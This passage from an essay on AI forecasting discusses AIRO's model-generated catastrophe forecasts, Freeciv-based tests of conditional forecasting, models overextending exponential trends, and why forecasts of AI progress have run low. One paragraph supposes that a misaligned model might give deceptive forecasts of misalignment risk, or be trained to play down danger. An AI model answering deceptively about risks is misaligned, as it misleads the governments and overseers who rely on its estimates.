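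Anyone can check the index forecast in March. Extending the trend that Cotra used in early 2026 gives a score of about 172 by then. The models' forecasts are somewhat higher, although a fair baseline would start from the September score. Trend lines for this index have a decent record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress.

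### Conditional questions in a strategy game

AIRO's launch paper includes preliminary forecasts that are conditional on government policies. These would be AIRO's most useful product if AI systems were good at conditional questions, but the systems in the institute's earlier test did badly on them. The people Astral Codex Ten interviewed thought the systems had somehow misunderstood what a condition was, and they expected gradual rather than sudden improvement.

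They also wrote that telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect very fast AI progress doesn't work, because the model raises all its AI-related forecasts without working out what those views imply. A factor like 1.42 could arise the same way.

Separating a policy's effect from the effects of ten yes-or-no background circumstances requires a forecast for each of their 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. No human panel would tolerate making that many forecasts, but an AI system could manage it. At least one company tries something similar. Nobody has published a study of how well it works, and such a study would be hard because only one version of events happens.

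Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) get around this in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on each civilization's cities, treasury, technology and territory. In one game, the Komi have 19 cities, and the researchers ask whether the Komi will have more than 25 at turn 240. The computer then plays on, so the answer is available at once. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and play the copy forward as well.

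One change switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other gave it 500 gold. For all nine models in the main comparison, forecasts that accounted for the change were closer to what happened in the altered game than the original forecasts were. Brier scores improved by between 0.013 and 0.062.

That is a weak test, since a forecast can improve and still be bad. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, the model's score was 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if".

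The nine models' average Brier score on ordinary forecasts in the game worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns ahead, which is also worse than guessing 50% every time. The game has no useful human comparison yet, because the ten people in a pilot did no better than they would have by spreading their probability evenly.

Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow scripts, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to governments and companies. Alexander defends the method by arguing that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in both settings, even if the real world is harder throughout. That seems plausible, but the 30-model comparison with ForecastBench supports it only indirectly. Models that did well on the Freeciv questions tended to do well on ForecastBench (a rank correlation of 0.43), but the comparison used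 ordinary questions, not conditional or causal ones.

### Growth that may stop

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used the same game to ask models for full ranges of future values, and compared their accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More capable models forecast better at 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). This problem bears directly on AI forecasting, because AI revenue, investment and computing power have all grown exponentially and might not continue to.

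To find out why, the researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them. More capable models again did worse. They did better when the growth was linear and the crash just as sudden, so crashes alone were not the cause. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, but barely moved the bottom. The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, hyperinflation and the American housing bubble.

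Telling the models what the data represented improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still extrapolated the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no scoring can miss how much probability a forecaster puts on extreme outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that a company's revenue will exceed $200 million, and it comes in at $80 million. Both get a Brier score of 0.36. But one had put a 10% chance on revenue above $400 million and the other had put the same chance on revenue above $40 billion. Only a score for the whole range, such as the CRPS, reflects that difference. In the Freeciv tests, capable models scored better on the Brier score but worse on the CRPS.

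AIRO picks its models by their scores on this index. Its catastrophe forecasts are probabilities of yes-or-no events, so the finding doesn't show that 0.47% is wrong. Its four models are also newer than most or all of those tested. The finding is a stronger reason for caution about automated forecasts of AI revenue or data-centre spending. Most such series have kept growing so far, so a model that extrapolates too aggressively would have a good record until growth slowed.

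### Checking a forecast of catastrophe

AIRO's forecast gives a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. If none happens, we will learn almost nothing about whether that figure was right. A forecast ten times higher, 4.7%, would have given that outcome a 95.3% chance, compared with AIRO's 99.53%, so the evidence would favour AIRO by a ratio of 1.04 to 1.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) sees an advantage in AIRO's smaller thresholds, which start at around a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. People can observe losses on that scale, and these may be informative about larger ones. How informative they are depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A tenth of the world's population is about 800,000 times a thousand deaths, or nearly six tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase halves the frequency, the largest events are about 60 times rarer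 than the smallest, but if each cuts it to a tenth, they are about 800,000 times rarer. A forecaster could have a perfect record on small incidents in either case.

Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. AIRO's launch figures rise with the horizon, and the AI-caused risk never exceeds the total, as logic requires. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handle nested questions of this kind reliably and stay calibrated when the wording changes, though it tested general questions rather than remote catastrophes. But consistency doesn't show that AIRO's figures are accurate, since they would be just as consistent if every one were divided by ten.

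*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to all such numbers on the grounds that no validated method produces them. One of its authors advises LEAP, so the objection doesn't extend to forecasting in general. AIRO's rationales and source lists partly meet the essay's demand that a government be able to explain the probabilities it acts on, but they don't validate AIRO's method.

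### Ten per cent, 241 times

Without a validated method, the models may be repeating what people have written. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one question from Grace and colleagues' survey, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The question had no deadline, and the models had no web access.

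| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 AI models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models' close agreement would be impressive if their errors were independent, but Kauk thinks they are more likely to be repeating their training data, which may include the survey itself. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. People also often choose 10%. Harford quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called that figure "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

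Some of the variation is harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of the danger, or more training on writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training.

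AIRO's models do their own research, so they can take recent events into account. They can also find the same surveys, LEAP's results and, unless the institute blocks access, the previous week's AIRO forecasts.

### Models judging their makers' products

All four of AIRO's launch models came from two companies whose products are part of the risk. A developer could train a model to play down the danger, either deliberately or by accident while training it to be reassuring. The available forecasts don't fit a simple pattern of company bias. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are both Anthropic models, yet their forecasts for 2050 differ at least threefold. Opus 5's 1.5% is also lower than the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, whom Harford quotes as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

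If a model were misaligned in a way that made its answers deceptive, its forecasts of misalignment risk would be least reliable when that risk was greatest. Taking the median of four models' forecasts helps only if the other three models' answers aren't deceptive in the same way.

These doubts would matter more if governments acted on the numbers automatically. Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that an outside agency build AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within one to twelve months if a lab deploys its model, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. The forecasters would have far more information than AIRO's models can find on the web. But they would answer conditional questions about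 rare events, and the agency would build them on models from the companies it was regulating. Since each forecaster would assess every lab, the agency could at least check whether any of them consistently gave lower risk estimates than the others for the company whose model it was built on.

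## Why forecasts of AI progress have often been too low

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities more often than overestimated them. AI systems have made this mistake too, and were among the forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Forecasters can learn to correct a mistake they keep making, but if they were surprised once by a few unusually fast years, a correction could make their next forecasts worse.

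### The record since 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of four benchmark scores through the company Hypermind. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the school competition problems in MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, a pace Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. The forecasts were also too low for the exam questions in MMLU, where forecasters expected 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%, but slightly too high for a test of how well image classifiers resist attempts to fool them.

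Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, lists many later forecasts that were too low, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

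Some prominent forecasts have instead been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four overestimated how much AI would do and how soon. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would soon make radiologists obsolete.

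| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (XPT superforecasters) | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Three AI companies' annualized revenue, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
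| Americans who call technology the top problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk) | Yes | No | Too high |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| AI wins the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup (Metaculus users, July) | 15% chance | Happened | Too low |
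| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 (top human and AI forecasters) | 5% chance | Happened | Too low |

These rows are not a random sample. Todd covers 18 months of very fast progress, and the Ledger selects bold claims, which are more likely to fail by being too optimistic. But in a broader test, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded experts' 2016 forecasts of when AI would reach 32 specific milestones as "just right" overall. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The underestimates are mainly of what AI systems can do and what AI companies earn, in forecasts from 2021 onwards.

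### The Millennium Prize forecast

The 5% forecast dates from summer 2026. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open. The proof shows that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six. Zvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI risk, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected this in 2035.

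Reports of the 5% forecast don't give the exact wording of the question, and the wording matters a great deal. LEAP's version counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had put the chance for 2027 at only 2% because of this rule. The institute's decision on the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication. If Navier–Stokes takes as long, LEAP's question for 2030 could resolve "no", and the experts' median forecast of 20% would get a good score even though AI had solved the problem four years before the deadline.

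The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was even stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

Other crowds did better. Metaculus users gave a 58% chance in answer to *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* In November 2025, users gave a 38% chance in answer to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Multiplying the two gives a rough 22% chance of an AI solution before 2028, about three times Todd's estimate of 7% by December 2027, though the two Metaculus forecasts come from different people and may date from different times.

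Mathematicians also had reason to expect a solution soon. In NPR's *AI solved one of math’s hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer said everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next of the seven Millennium problems to be solved. A forecaster who imagined AI working on a typical Millennium problem would have given too low a forecast, because the question required only the easiest one.

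### Testing the explanations

Good forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and in AI this can anchor them to a slower past. One Millennium Prize problem had been solved in 25 years, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year that anyone will solve another. Mayland preferred to use a longer period because the seven problems had been around for roughly 100 years on average. One solution in about 700 problem-years implies a chance of under 1% a year that any of the remaining six will be solved. The 5% forecast for an AI solution in the second half of 2026 looks like a small upward adjustment from either figure. This is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove it, because nobody has published the reasoning behind the 5%.

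Todd's account gives more direct evidence that people failed to extend a visible trend. He writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does going from 10% to about 18%. Someone who treats the first gain as just two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

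But forecasters can also extend trends too far. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach about 90% because scores often climb quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI found that only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested. On RE-Bench, some forecasts were above about 1.82, the highest score the benchmark's designers thought possible.

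Outdated starting figures affected several surveys. If a quantity grows fivefold a year, a figure that is four months old is too low by a factor of 5^(4/12), or about 1.7. For an economy growing at 2% a year, the same delay causes an error of less than 1%. An outdated figure contributed to the low forecast of 2025 revenue, though Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth. Outdated figures don't always produce low forecasts. Some respondents started from a SWE-bench score of 55% when OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%, and the median forecast was still too high.

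Disbelief that investment would continue clearly lowered the XPT's forecasts of spending on training runs. Participants argued that costs could not keep rising at the same rate, that large companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of data would keep models small. This disbelief probably lowered their forecasts of benchmark scores too, but that is harder to show. Sceptics were not the only people to underestimate revenue; *AI 2027* did too. Heavy investment also made possible some results that a forecaster might have ruled out. According to ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* (in Estonian), OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

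Finally, researchers often choose questions because they look hard. A new benchmark is more useful if current models fail it, so its scores start near zero and have much more room to rise than to fall. Problems that are hard for people may also be less hard for machines. Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and original mathematics. Forecasts did better on the 2016 milestones and on public concern, where nobody selected for difficulty in this way, which is consistent with this explanation. But public concern also depends on how people react to AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing hard questions from that of slow social change.

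### Many misses or one

Some forecasting researchers doubt that the low forecasts need explaining. Events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance still happen 5% of the time, and AI outcomes tend to move together. If language models improve faster than expected, results in mathematics, programming and revenue will all exceed forecasts at once, so many of the misses may have the same cause.

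The size of this effect depends on the correlation between forecasting errors. Suppose there are n questions, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent questions, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty questions with ρ = 0.5 therefore carry as much information about average bias as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent questions. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions, m, can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a thousand questions would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. If ρ were 0.2, twenty questions would be equivalent to about four.

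Suppose that 18 of 20 outcomes are above the median forecast. If the questions were independent, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries. But if the correlation between outcomes is 0.5, the 20 questions provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. The result is then more like two coin tosses that both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI questions, but 0.5 seems plausible for benchmark scores in the same year.

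This argument is weaker when the forecasts come from different years. A person forecasting in 2025 knew about the progress of 2022 to 2024 and could adjust for it. If forecasters learn fully from each surprise, their next error is as likely to be high as low. Steinhardt's forecasters were mostly too low in 2021, as were the XPT's participants on AI in 2022. The AI Digest respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025, and LEAP's panelists were again too low on the benchmark results so far. Three low rounds out of four suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but four fair coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time.

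The size of the misses may be better evidence of a problem. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and top forecasters later gave the Millennium result a 5% chance. If those forecasts were well calibrated and the events independent, the chance of both happening would be about 1 in 870. That figure overstates the evidence, because people remember these two forecasts for having failed. A fair test would need every AI forecast that the same groups made at similar probabilities, including those for events that never happened.

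### Possible corrections

Trend models are a sensible place to start. In the XPT, the median forecast did not beat a simple trend line across all resolved questions, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he put more weight on the recent trend and on the way benchmark scores rise. But choosing the trend is difficult. At the end of 2024, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. If the odds of solving a problem grew by the same factor in 2026 as in 2025, the score at the end of 2026 would be 60% if 2025 is taken to have started at 24%, and 96% if it is taken to have started at 2%. The 96% forecast was much closer to the actual score, but a forecaster could easily have dismissed the jump from o3 as exceptional.

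Some evidence supports giving more weight to people who know AI. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. But the Ledger's failed predictions include several from company leaders, who also benefit from raising expectations. General expertise is not enough either. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost identical probabilities for 2030, 20.4% and 20.5%.

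Knowing what the laboratories were working on may have mattered more. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Later press reports suggested that Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes. The solution came from another company, a few months later than he had suggested, but Mayland was right to take the statement seriously. Mayland also had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and forecasting experience should improve that skill. This is an argument for combining the two kinds of forecaster and weighting them by their records on AI questions, once those records are long enough.

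Frequent updating would correct outdated figures, but it helps more with quantities that change gradually, such as revenue, than with sudden events. Forecasters could have revised their dates for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after OpenAI's result in September, yet according to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof appeared they still expected it in 2035. A late update may also improve a forecast's score without giving anyone much more time to prepare.

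The past errors vary too much for a fixed upward correction to work. Combined revenue at the end of 2025 was 1.9 times the median forecast. Multiplying other forecasts by the same factor would have raised the one for public concern from 2% to 3.8%, further from the actual 0.625%, and the one for SWE-bench to an impossible 167%. Revenue forecasts are not always too low, either. Todd predicted that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but wrote in October that this might prove too optimistic. Multiplying his forecast by 1.9 would raise it to $428 billion.

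The correction would also rest on very little evidence if years of correlated misses count as only a few independent ones, and it would do the most damage if growth suddenly stopped. Widening the forecast ranges is safer. Forecasters could first give probabilities for slow, expected and fast AI progress overall, then forecast each benchmark or revenue figure under each scenario. Combining those forecasts would put more probability on many results being high together or low together, without assuming that the next surprise will be in the same direction as the last.
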